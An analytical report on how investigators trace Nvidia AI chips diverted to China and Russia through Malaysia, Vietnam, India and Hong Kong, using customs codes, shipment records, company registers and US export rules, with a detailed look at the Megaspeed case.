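Not everything that reaches Hong Kong continues to the mainland. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes a reseller in the Chinese city of Foshan that advertised 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in October 2026. The servers were in Malaysia, and the company planned to ship them to Hong Kong and then to Russia "or any other country by agreement". The advertisement does not prove that the servers were delivered, but WireScreen also found records on 52WMB of the same company sending semiconductors and servers to Russian firms. A Malaysian export record for such a shipment might name only the Hong Kong consignee. The shipment would need a US licence whether it went to the mainland or to Russia, but counting chips sent to Russia as part of China's computing power would be a mistake.

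### Why customs codes can't identify an AI chip

HS codes work badly for finding AI chips in trade data because the international code has only six digits, too few to separate an AI server from other computers. Finished computers come under heading 8471, and their parts under 8473. A processor not yet mounted on a board belongs under 8542.31, together with the cheap controllers in household appliances.

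According to TrendForce, Nvidia classifies its AI servers under customs code 8471.50 and its graphics cards under 8473.30. But the Taiwanese agency behind some of the figures on Malaysia publishes only four-digit totals, so its total for 8471 combines AI servers worth several hundred thousand dollars with cheap laptops.

Countries can add their own digits, and the United States uses ten-digit codes, but even these don't isolate AI hardware. In March 2026, US customs ruled on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 trays with four Nvidia GPUs each. The codes in that ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), include 8471.50.0150. Four months later, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) put a small desktop motherboard with an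 AMD processor under the same code.

Parts are no easier to identify by tariff code. In a case before the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026), the importer argues that Nvidia boards for mining cryptocurrency belong under 8473.30.1180. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (2021) had used that code for an ordinary computer motherboard.

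Another code for parts, 8473.30.5100, covers both an AI accelerator that plugs into a server and an external graphics unit, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) and *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025). So a search under one American code would miss some AI accelerators and return many other goods.

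Comparisons between countries have to use the first six digits of a product's trade code, because countries share only those digits. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a market study based on trade data, gives 8473.30.1180 as the main code for GPUs but uses 847330 for its figures, because not every country reports the longer code. Its "GPU" totals therefore include other computer parts.

HS codes still help narrow a search and spot contradictions, such as a complete server listed under the code for a spare part. To identify the chip, an analyst has to rely mostly on the free-text description. A part number is better than a model name because it can distinguish versions of the same product. A server's model name may not be enough to identify its chips. Dell's PowerEdge XE9680, for example, comes with either Nvidia or AMD chips, so the analyst also needs the specification.

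### How an analyst follows a shipment

C4ADS's summary gives the results of its trade analysis but not the steps. The sequence below is how this kind of work is generally done, and C4ADS may have done some of it differently.

1. Search the descriptions for chip names, part numbers and server models, including misspellings. Then read the results, because a search for "A100" also finds cables and heat sinks for an A100, along with unrelated products that happen to have the same number.

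2. Remove duplicates. A consignment from India to Malaysia can appear as an Indian export and again as a Malaysian import, and two data vendors may sell the same entry in slightly different forms. A single delivery may also take up several lines, one for each type of goods.

3. Divide the declared value by the quantity. Shenzhen University paid about $38,000 per H100 in 2026. If a record lists "H100" at $200 apiece, the goods are probably accessories or the value is wrong. If it lists one piece at $300,000, the piece is probably a server.

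4. Look for a firm that imports a model and later exports it. The dates have to be in the right order, and the firm shouldn't export more units than it could have received. An importer that runs its own data centre has an obvious reason to keep the hardware, whereas a small trading company with no data centre probably means to sell it.

5. Identify the consignee. The name may belong to the buyer, but it may also be that of a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others. Finding out who controls the consignee requires company records.

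The argument depends mainly on matching import records to export records. An export record alone may still support a good case that restricted chips went to Hong Kong, but the supplier remains unknown. An import record without a later export shows even less, since the chips may be in use where they arrived.

### The 50 shipments

The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025 were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each.

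| Goods | Date | Approximate price each |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboards for H100s, sold by Lenovo in the United States | October 2024 | $180,000 |
| Super Micro and Dell servers with restricted chips, sold within a Chinese group | May and June 2025 | $299,000 |
| Ready-built racks with eight B200s, sold in China | Mid-2025 | Up to $489,000 |

The baseboard price comes from The Wire China, which describes the sale of 60 boards for $10.8 million. A baseboard connects up to eight GPUs but lacks the rest of the server. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese tax invoices revealed the sale of 308 servers for $92 million. The price of the B200 racks comes from the *Financial Times* article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

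The average shipment in the C4ADS data is therefore worth slightly less than one eight-GPU server of the H100 generation. At the price in the tax invoices, all 50 shipments would equal about 45 servers, or 360 chips. The number of chips would be much larger if they were mostly A100s. A public institution in Shenzhen paid about $12,000 per A100 in 2026, and at that price the $13.4 million total would buy around 1,100.

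The average of $268,000 is consistent with a trade in single servers, but also with a mix of a few large deliveries and many small parcels. If one of the 50 shipments was worth $5 million, the others would average only $171,000. Declared values also differ from market prices, particularly when the buyer and seller belong to the same group and can choose the invoice price.

Whether chips were restricted also depends on when they shipped. A shipment of A800s or H800s from early 2023, before the rules widened, would not count as restricted. C4ADS classes all 50 as restricted, and a breakdown by model and month would let others check this.

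Court cases support parts of the route. Fortune (2026) reports that US prosecutors described a scheme in which 400 A100s went to China between October 2024 and January 2025, with Malaysia and Thailand as transit countries. This evidence is largely independent of trade databases and makes Malaysia's place in the C4ADS findings more believable, though it doesn't corroborate any specific shipment among the 50.

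The same cases suggest that C4ADS's list of countries is incomplete. It omits Thailand and Singapore, although the 60 Lenovo baseboards flew from New York to Hong Kong via Singapore, according to The Wire China. Investigators who rely on trade data will find routes through countries whose records are for sale and describe the goods properly. Vietnam, India and Malaysia may be prominent partly for that reason.

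### The trail from Etron Vietnam

An earlier investigation, published in May 2025 by the research group All Eyes on Wagner (also known as INPACT), gives more detail about individual shipments. It analyzed six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total, or about $107,000 per shipment.

In one case, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent shipments of eight and sixteen A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong in July and October 2024. All Eyes on Wagner linked Etron Vietnam to China through the website that an electronics trade association listed for the company. It then used a press article to identify Elb International as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange.

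The manufacturer's own reports provide better evidence for these links. Suzhou Etron Technologies' annual report for 2024, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), lists Etron Vietnam as the group's Vietnamese subsidiary and ELB International as a group company. Both still appear in its *2025 年年度报告* (2026). The evidence that both firms belong to the group is therefore very strong, and it means that one part of a Chinese group was shipping to another.

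That leaves little doubt about who controlled the goods when they left Vietnam and when they arrived in Hong Kong, but it also makes the shipments look more like an ordinary transfer between offices than the work of a smuggling network. FinancialReports' *SUZHOU ETRON TECHNOLOGIES CO.,LTD* describes a business that assembles circuit boards, integrates complete systems and tests electronics for other companies. Such a firm might handle GPUs that belong to a customer, or send boards between sites for testing. It might also have bought 24 A100s for use in China.

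Moving the chip would require a licence for any of these purposes, because US rules apply whether or not anyone sells it. But the purpose affects what we can infer from the case about demand in China, since a board that a factory tests and sends back doesn't add to anyone's computing power for long.

The trail has two gaps. The first is who supplied the 24 chips to Etron Vietnam. All Eyes on Wagner found that A100s reach Vietnam from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan, but this describes imports into the country in general. The second gap is between Hong Kong and Suzhou. All Eyes on Wagner treats the mainland parent as the destination, which is reasonable because Elb International was set up to buy electronics and expand overseas. But that role could also include buying goods for the group's factories outside China.

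### A mislabelled H100

The investigation's other trail, through Malaysia, is weaker. In February and March 2025, a Malaysian logistics firm sent two shipments by air to a company in Chengdu. Their descriptions were "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100".

Nvidia does not make a GeForce H100. GeForce is its brand for gaming cards, and the H100 is for data centres. All Eyes on Wagner suggests that the sender may have been trying to disguise an H100. This is possible, but anyone hiding an H100 would have had good reason to leave "H100" out of the description. A clerk who assumed that every Nvidia card is a GeForce could easily have written the same thing.

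The value per piece would help distinguish H100s from gaming cards, because an H100 costs many times as much as most gaming cards. But All Eyes on Wagner gives only the combined value of all six shipments.

"A100 GPU baseboard" is ambiguous too. All Eyes on Wagner takes it to mean a complete A100 card, but a baseboard is normally the large circuit board that holds several GPUs. The one shipped may have had four or eight A100s on it, or none if it was a spare part. The declared value or weight would again narrow this down.

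The logistics firm appears to have acted as a forwarder, so the records don't identify the supplier. All Eyes on Wagner found A100s arriving in Malaysia in 2024 from a company in Mumbai, but the importers were other Malaysian firms, and nothing connects those firms to the shipments for Chengdu. Shipments from India to Malaysia and from Malaysia to China are both documented, but there is no evidence that the same chips made both journeys.

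All Eyes on Wagner could not find the company at the Chinese end of the route, only its address in Chengdu's high-tech zone. The group suggests that the chips could benefit a Huawei computing centre in the area. An address in a large business district is very weak evidence for this, and Huawei makes its own AI chips.

These six shipments may be among the 50 that C4ADS counted, since they involve the same transit countries and fall within the same period. If all six are included, the remaining 44 average about $290,000, even closer to the price of an eight-GPU server. The two investigations confirm each other independently only if their underlying records are different.

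### Matching imports with exports

In 2024, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan and also sent hardware to Beijing. Because the same firm was on both sides, this trail, unlike the Malaysian one, doesn't require guessing how the goods got from an importer to an exporter.

C4ADS calls the exported hardware only "similar" to the imports, which weakens the case. The case would be strong if the exports had the same markings for restricted chips as the imports, but servers of the same general type could have held permitted chips or no GPUs at all.

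The best example of matching by quantity involves Russia rather than China. In October 2024 Bloomberg used data from ImportGenius and NBD to trace Dell servers from Malaysia through India to Russia. *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (Law, 2024) summarises Bloomberg's findings that India imported 1,407 PowerEdge XE9680 servers from Malaysia between March and August 2024, and that 1,111 servers of that model went from India to Russia. The exporter was Shreya Life Sciences, a little-known pharmaceutical company in Mumbai.

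Both sets of records list the same server model, and the exports equal 79% of the imports. The shipping documents gave Malaysia as the country of origin for at least 834 of the servers bound for Russia. The specifications showed that 998 of the Russia-bound servers contained H100s, so Bloomberg didn't have to infer which chips they held from the server's name.

Most of these are probably the same machines that had arrived from Malaysia. But the import figure covers all of India, and the country of origin may only be where Dell assembled the server. The records are much better evidence of the overall flow of servers than of the route any one server took.

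The 50 shipments in *Covert Compute* would be harder to match in this way. A firm that imports 1,000 unusual servers and exports 800 stands out, but when a firm imports ten common servers and exports one, the quantities don't show whether the exported machine was new, old or faulty.

### Other explanations for the same record

Records of an incoming and an onward shipment can match on company and model but refer to different units. Each of the following situations can produce records that look like diversion, and each would leave traces in fields that commercial databases often omit.

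| Explanation | What the trade data would show | What would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm exported a different unit of the same model | An import followed by an export | Serial numbers on both records |
| A faulty chip went for repair or back to a supplier | A few units going to China, perhaps with a record of their return | Customs procedure code, serial numbers, repair invoice |
| A company moved its own equipment | A sender and consignee in the same group | Ownership records, invoice, later location of the equipment |
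| Someone described the goods wrongly | A restricted model name with an odd price or HS code | Part number, value per piece, weight |
| Hong Kong was only a stop on the way | A consignee in Hong Kong | Onward waybill, final delivery address |

Some GPUs shipped to China may be going there for repair. Particle.news' *Over $1 Billion of Nvidia AI Chips Smuggled Into China* reports that repair firms in Shenzhen service up to 500 smuggled Nvidia chips a month, so the skills to fix these products exist there. A data centre in Southeast Asia might send a broken GPU to such a firm and get it back weeks later. The export record would look the same as a sale unless it included the procedure code that customs authorities use to separate ordinary sales from repairs, returns and temporary exports.

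Repair is a poor explanation for large shipments. Owners in China can have their chips fixed within the country, and few owners elsewhere would have sixteen A100s fail at once. Repair is much more plausible for a single card with a low declared value than for a complete server at full price.

Analysts can easily check a shipment's weight against its description without the manufacturer's help. The *Financial Times* article describes the eight-GPU B200 rack as close to 150 kg with its packaging, whereas a single graphics card weighs a kilogram or two. If Etron Vietnam's consignment of eight A100s weighed about 15 kg, it probably consisted of loose cards. A weight well over 100 kg would suggest a complete server. Neither weight would prove that the chips were A100s, but if a record listed a gaming card at the weight of a server, something in the record would be wrong.

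False descriptions can also hide real diversion. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), which is about tariff evasion, lists relabelling, repackaging, re-invoicing and false claims of origin among the methods. Relabelled goods also appear in the US prosecutions that EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarises. Changing the label or invoice can falsify the fields that analysts search, so searching by model name will miss the senders who took the most trouble to conceal their goods.

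C4ADS found shipments whose descriptions named a restricted chip openly enough for an outsider to spot it. Some of the senders may not have known about the US rules, or may have seen no risk because the export was legal where they were. Others may have had an innocent reason or even a licence. Such an open description makes it more likely that the goods were what the record said, but it is weak evidence that the sender knew of any wrongdoing.

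Serial numbers would be the best way to tell these explanations apart. If a server in China has the same serial number as one the manufacturer sold to a customer in Malaysia, that server was moved, however the records describe it. If only the models match, they could be different machines. In a case from late 2026, Chinese loan records listed Nvidia Blackwell equipment at a facility in Shanghai, while the server maker Gigabyte said that racks had been shipped to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*. Both accounts could be true, and comparing the serial numbers in Shanghai with Gigabyte's sales records would show whether they refer to the same machines.

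## How do company records reveal who owns a chip buyer?

The consignee in a shipment record is often a small private company. Trade data can't show who owns it, but company registers sometimes can. C4ADS's claim about Megaspeed is about the company's owners, not where the chips went.

Ownership matters because, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send restricted chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. If Megaspeed had such a parent, exporters needed licences for its restricted chips even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. An investigator who proved the ownership could therefore show that licences were required without tracing any chips to China.

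### What the registers disclose

Companies report changes in directors and shareholders to the registry, and outsiders can usually get an extract of the record for a small fee. Four registries matter most for the routes described so far.

| Place | What outsiders can see | What is missing or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Directors, shareholders and their shares, registered address, former names, many private companies' accounts | The register of controllers |
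| Malaysia | Directors, shareholders, addresses, former names, summary accounts | The register of beneficial owners |
| Hong Kong | Directors, shareholders, registered office, former names | Private companies' accounts; the register of significant controllers, which each company keeps itself |
| Mainland China | Directors, address, history of changes, shareholders of limited liability companies | Current shareholders of unlisted joint-stock companies; many companies' finances; the register of beneficial owners |

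A public register names the legal shareholder, who may hold the shares for someone else. The beneficial owner is the person or body that ultimately owns or controls the company, directly or through other companies. All four places require companies to identify their beneficial owners, but none lets the general public see that information. C4ADS therefore has to infer who the beneficial owners are, although the Singapore police can look them up.

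Even the closed registers can omit owners, because a company generally has to report only people who hold at least about 25% of its shares, or 20% in Malaysia, or who control it in some other way. In Singapore, five partners with 20% each could all fall below the threshold.

Ownership records can also be out of date. A Hong Kong company's annual return lists its shareholders on one day of the year. If they sell their shares the following week, the public file may show the old owners for months. The legal question is who owned the buyer when the exporter shipped the chips, so an investigator needs old extracts as well as the current one.

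A registered address is weak evidence about a company. A company needs one to receive official letters, but it doesn't have to work there, and hundreds of companies may share the address of a firm that handles their paperwork. An AFP report carried in The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed* (2026), describes the registered address of Megaspeed (Thailand) as a two-desk office in a Bangkok coworking space. Such an office would suit either a shell company or a real business whose servers are in someone else's data centre.

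People's names can mislead too. Megaspeed's former executive Alice Huang is also known as Huang Le, a spelling that could stand for several combinations of Chinese characters. If a "Huang Le" is listed as a director of another company, the investigator needs the characters, an identity number or a shared address before treating the two as the same person.

### Building an ownership chain

An investigator starts with the buyer's shareholders. If one of them is a company, the investigator looks up that company's shareholders in its own register, and so on. The chain may end with a person, a state body or a listed company with thousands of shareholders. It may also stop at a company in a place such as the Cayman Islands, where the public register doesn't name shareholders.

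It often helps to start with the parent company's records instead of the buyer's, as with Suzhou Etron and its Vietnamese subsidiary. A listed parent has auditors and must by law report its main subsidiaries.

Multiplying the ownership percentages along a chain of companies gives the top company's economic interest in the one at the bottom. Suppose Alpha, a company in Shenzhen, owns 60% of Beta in Hong Kong, and Beta owns 50% of Gamma, a Singapore company that buys servers. Alpha's economic interest in Gamma is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 30%. If Gamma pays out $10 million in profits, Beta receives $5 million, and Alpha's share of that is $3 million.

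Alpha's control over Gamma could be much greater than 30%. Alpha has a majority in Beta, so it decides how Beta votes. If ten passive investors with 5% each hold the rest of Gamma, Beta will win almost every vote, and Alpha can in practice decide where Gamma's servers go.

Alpha's control over Gamma could also be much smaller. If one founder holds the other half of Gamma, appoints its directors and has the casting vote, Beta can't outvote the founder. Alpha still has its 30% of the profits but can't order Gamma to ship a server anywhere. The register shows the same percentages in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need Gamma's constitution or a shareholders' agreement, which is usually private.

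Some links involve neither ownership nor control. A past investment shows where a company once got money, but it gives the investor no say today unless the investor kept something, such as a board seat or a right to buy back the shares. Personal ties, such as a director's nationality or former employer, are even weaker evidence. They can justify looking for a hidden shareholder, but they don't show that there is one.

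### Two rules that depend on ownership

Under a rule from November 2023, advanced chips need a licence if they are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement covers every destination outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May.

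BIS had to confirm this because its own actions had confused some exporters. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the Biden administration moved the requirement into a broader set of rules in January 2025. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new parts of those rules, and some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS confirmed that the older requirement had applied all along. Crowell & Moring advised exporters to find out who ultimately owns their customers, wherever those customers operate.

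The guidance sets no percentage at which a shareholder becomes an "ultimate parent". Alpha would clearly be Gamma's ultimate parent if it owned all of Beta and Beta owned all of Gamma. But if Alpha owned 60% of Beta and Beta owned exactly 50% of Gamma, whether Alpha counts could depend on who runs Gamma.

Under the other rule, which BIS calls the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its owners if organisations on the Entity List together own at least 50% of it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, 2025). Previously, the restrictions didn't apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. BIS was concerned that listed companies could avoid the restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries.

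The Affiliates Rule tests each step in an ownership chain separately instead of multiplying percentages along the chain. A company that meets the 50% test becomes subject to the restrictions, and so does the next company if the first owns enough of it. In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of Company C, for a total of 50%, and Company C owns 50% of Company D. The restrictions therefore apply to Company D, although the listed companies' combined economic interest in it is only 25%. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has long counted indirect ownership this way.

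As a result, the restrictions can miss a company even when the listed owner has a larger economic interest in it. If Alpha were on the Entity List, its restrictions would reach Gamma through the 60% and 50% stakes, although Alpha's economic interest in Gamma would be 30%. If Alpha instead owned 40% of Beta and Beta owned all of Gamma, Alpha's economic interest would rise to 40%, but the restrictions would not reach Gamma.

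BIS treats even a minority stake as a warning sign that the exporter should investigate if a listed company holds a large one or shares directors with the customer. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of its customer, but can't find out how much, must resolve the question or have a licence or an exception before shipping. Exporters can be liable even if they didn't know that the rule applied to their customer. Uncertainty about ownership can therefore stop a sale, but it leaves an outside investigator with only an unproven suspicion.

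| | Headquarters rule | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Foreign companies that are at least half owned by listed organisations |
| Goods covered | Advanced chips and products that contain them | Whatever the owner's listing covers |
| How ownership counts | Location of the ultimate parent, with no percentage in the May 2026 guidance | 50% at each step |
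| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Suspended |

The Affiliates Rule applied for only about six weeks. The Treasury Secretary announced its suspension in a television interview on 30 October 2025, according to *Was It Bird?* (2025), a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The suspension began on 10 November and was due to end a year later. Days before it was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return then unless BIS acts again.

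In the meantime, BIS has to list subsidiaries by name. When it blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, it also added Megaspeed's parent company and its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, The New Indian Express reports. The parent would have needed its own entry even under the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions from a listed company to its subsidiaries but not to its parent.

### Who owns Megaspeed?

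Published accounts of Megaspeed's origins seem to conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* dates Megaspeed's formation to 2023, after the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road set up an offshore entity in Singapore. But AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name.

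Both accounts probably describe the same company, which 7Road's group set up in 2015 and which separated from the group in 2023. A register is a good way to check this, because a Singapore company keeps its registration number when it changes its name, and the number begins with the year of registration.

Megaspeed's former name is strong evidence that it started inside the 7Road group, but doesn't show who has owned it since the separation. The headquarters rule took effect on 17 November 2023, so the legal question is who Megaspeed's ultimate parent was each time an exporter shipped restricted chips to it after that date. The most useful records would be the share transfers from 2023 onward. A sale to an independent buyer would have ended 7Road's ownership, but if the buyer was holding the shares on 7Road's behalf, 7Road would still have been the real owner.

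*Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) cites Singapore government records, as reported by Hong Kong media, that show Megaspeed had assets of $75 in 2022 and nearly $3 billion in 2024. If the 2022 figure is right, Megaspeed had almost no assets when 7Road parted with it, and the money for the chips came later.

A company can own $3 billion of servers because its shareholders paid for them, a bank lent it the money or customers paid in advance. The growth in assets doesn't show which of these happened, but the liabilities in the same accounts would help to. The source of the money could matter more than the list of shareholders, because a customer that had financed most of the servers might have a great deal of influence over their use without owning any shares.

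Descriptions of the Chinese state's role in Megaspeed vary widely. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called the company a spin-off of "Chinese government-owned cloud company 7Road". Tom's Hardware refers to government financial backing for the Singapore entity. In the *Time* article *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to "historical Chinese state investment" through a complex network of companies.

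These claims differ. If a state fund had once bought a small stake in 7Road, *Time*'s description would be accurate but the senator's would not. *Time*'s wording is the most careful of the three, mainly because of the word "historical." Past state investment is a reason to ask whether the state kept any rights over the company, but it doesn't by itself mean that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent in 2024.

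C4ADS is even more cautious when it uses the phrase "may have ties". Its summary doesn't name the owners or give their stakes, and a "tie" could be anything from a controlling state shareholder to a director who once worked in Beijing. "May" also leaves open whether any ties exist. The claim justifies an inquiry by an agency that can demand the full records, but it is far from enough to show that Megaspeed's purchases needed licences.

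Even proof that a Chinese citizen owned Megaspeed might not be enough, because the May 2026 guidance refers to an ultimate parent *company*. A Singapore business owned directly by someone from Shanghai might have no parent company in China.

However, the rule also covers companies whose own headquarters are in China, and personal details about executives are more relevant to that question. Cotton's letter, which draws on a *New York Times* investigation, describes Megaspeed's executives as mostly based in China and its chief executive, James Tan, as a Singaporean living in Shanghai. If the people who ran Megaspeed did so from Shanghai, BIS could argue that its real headquarters were there, regardless of who held the shares. An executive's home address would support that argument, but BIS would also need evidence of where the executives made decisions, such as board minutes or contracts.

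China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes Megaspeed's best-known public response, a statement from 23 December 2025 that inspections had found "no evidence" of illicit chip transfers. The quoted passages don't mention ownership. Under the headquarters rule, a licence could have been required even if no chips went to China, so the denial could be true and still leave the ownership question open. In November 2026 Megaspeed said it was investigating whether it had complied with the export controls.

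The Entity List decision indicates that Megaspeed has a corporate parent, but it doesn't establish who Megaspeed's ultimate owners are either. BIS can list a company for posing a significant risk of acting against US interests without establishing who ultimately owns it.

### Two Chinese-owned customers in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published in November, covers two companies whose owners were easier to find and identifies both as Chinese-owned. The companies, RiCloud AI and Aivres, both have partner status with Nvidia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026). Some of the chips later went to companies in Southeast Asia through leases or sales. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

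RiCloud AI runs data centres and is based in San Jose. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that CBS used dozens of corporate filings and court records to identify its parent company as Yuxing InfoTech. CBS also found that RiCloud's chief executive had graduated from a Chinese military university, but this personal tie adds little to the evidence of ownership. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as domestic, which is accurate for a delivery to San Jose but does not reveal the parent company.

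Aivres makes servers, and its history shows how much an investigator can learn by comparing successive reports from the same parent. California's public filings list a corporation's officers and directors but not its shareholders, so reports from the Chinese side are especially valuable. Asia Times traces the main steps:

- In March 2023 BIS put Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, on the Entity List.
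- In August 2023 a listed Inspur company, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, reported that it wholly owned a US distributor called Aivres Systems. An earlier filing had called the distributor Inspur Systems.
- In April 2024 the same company published an annual report that no longer mentioned Aivres.
- In March 2025 BIS listed six more Inspur subsidiaries, but not Aivres.
- In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Inspur held 33% of Aivres.

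The August 2023 report is strong evidence because the owner itself stated that it held the whole company. The evidence for later years is less consistent. A Chinese financial columnist describes Aivres as a sister company of the listed firm, which would put both in the same group. Other Chinese commentators claim that China Greatwall Technology, a state-owned company that isn't on the Entity List, now has full control, but they cite no official announcement. If Greatwall owned all of Aivres, Inspur could not still hold 33%, so unless these accounts describe different dates, they can't all be right.

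The name change proves little about motive. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, notes that it followed the blacklisting of the parent. A company might change its name then to hide the connection, or because it was losing customers over it. The fall in Inspur's stake matters much more, because it could affect which rules apply.

Yet the Affiliates Rule wouldn't cover Aivres even if Inspur owned all of it, because the rule is suspended and applies only to foreign companies, and Aivres is American. A 33% stake would also be below the rule's threshold. The headquarters rule doesn't apply either, because it covers destinations outside the United States, and Nvidia isn't exporting chips when it delivers them to a customer in California. Nvidia would break the law if it knew that the customer was going to export them illegally, but Chinese ownership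 alone doesn't show that.

The legal questions start when Aivres ships its servers abroad. The *New York Times* found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to Asia Times. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

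Whether those exports needed licences depended largely on who received the servers. If a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia bought them, the headquarters rule applied. Before the November 2026 rule, exporters generally treated a sale as lawful if the buyer was a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent that rented out the computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, some of BIS's claims in that rule about the legal status of earlier rentals are "contestable".

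The new rule makes the ownership of data centres and their customers more important. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to check whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The older headquarters rule would still require a licence if a Californian company with a Chinese parent received the chips at its own data centre in Malaysia, even though the company might seem to qualify for the new rule's exemption for American buyers.

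Aivres and Megaspeed are also connected by trade, as Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed got its Nvidia hardware through Aivres and not directly from Nvidia. Buying from a Chinese-owned supplier doesn't make the buyer Chinese-owned. But Aivres would have needed a licence to send Megaspeed restricted chips if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, and the public records don't establish whether it was.

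## What is known about Megaspeed's chips?

The location of Megaspeed's hardware is a separate question from who owns the company. Nvidia and US officials have inspected some of its sites, so outsiders can compare what the inspectors saw with the customs records.

### From $2 billion to $4.6 billion

In October 2025 The New York Times put Megaspeed's imports at nearly $2 billion. It used Malaysian records of more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix, a subsidiary that Megaspeed had set up in Malaysia. The average shipment was worth a little under $10 million, over 30 times the average of the 50 shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China.

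One entry in these records, dated 27 June 2024, covers $25.4 million of servers that Aivres flew from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The description names the H800, so there is little doubt about the chip. At about $300,000 per server, the shipment would have held around 85 servers, or 680 GPUs. The entry's HS code was 8471.80, not the 8471.50 that Nvidia uses for AI servers, so a search by the usual code would have missed it. The entry is much weaker evidence of where the servers went, because reporters who visited Speedmatrix's address on the shipping records found a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign.

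Two months later, Bloomberg published a total more than twice as large. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) repeats Bloomberg's findings.

| | The New York Times, October 2025 | Bloomberg, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Import records | Malaysia | Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Data company | ImportGenius | Big Trade Data |
| Period | June 2024 to June 2025 | 2023 to November 2025 |
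| Total | Nearly $2 billion | At least $4.6 billion, for 136,000 GPUs |

The longer period explains only part of the $2.6 billion difference. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the date in 2025 when Nvidia says it cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Even if all of that hardware arrived in time to count toward the December 2025 total, it would account for less than a third of the difference.

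Most of the rest probably comes from shipments that the *New York Times* records didn't include. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start (the government scrapped it before it took effect). If "most" refers to value, Megaspeed bought more than $2.3 billion of hardware in those weeks, but the *New York Times* counted only about $1 billion for the nine months that include them. Some of the hardware may have arrived later, gone to Indonesia, or gone to a Megaspeed company other than Speedmatrix.

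Bloomberg's total works out to about $34,000 per GPU, which is a plausible price because it is close to the $37,000 implied by the Chinese tax invoices for eight-GPU servers.

C4ADS took its $4.6 billion figure from these news reports, so its report doesn't independently confirm it. C4ADS dates the imports from 2022 to 2025, whereas Bloomberg's count starts in 2023, when Megaspeed separated from 7Road. C4ADS doesn't explain the earlier date. Megaspeed is very unlikely to have made significant imports in 2022, because it reportedly had assets of $75 that year. Even at the end of 2023 it had only $5.7 million in cash, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). The date may be a mistake, or C4ADS may have counted from the start of the export controls, but neither would change the total.

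### How many chips did inspectors see?

More than half of the 136,000 GPUs, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells. When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to inventory details that US officials received. If "a few thousand" means 5,000, at least 63,000 were somewhere else.

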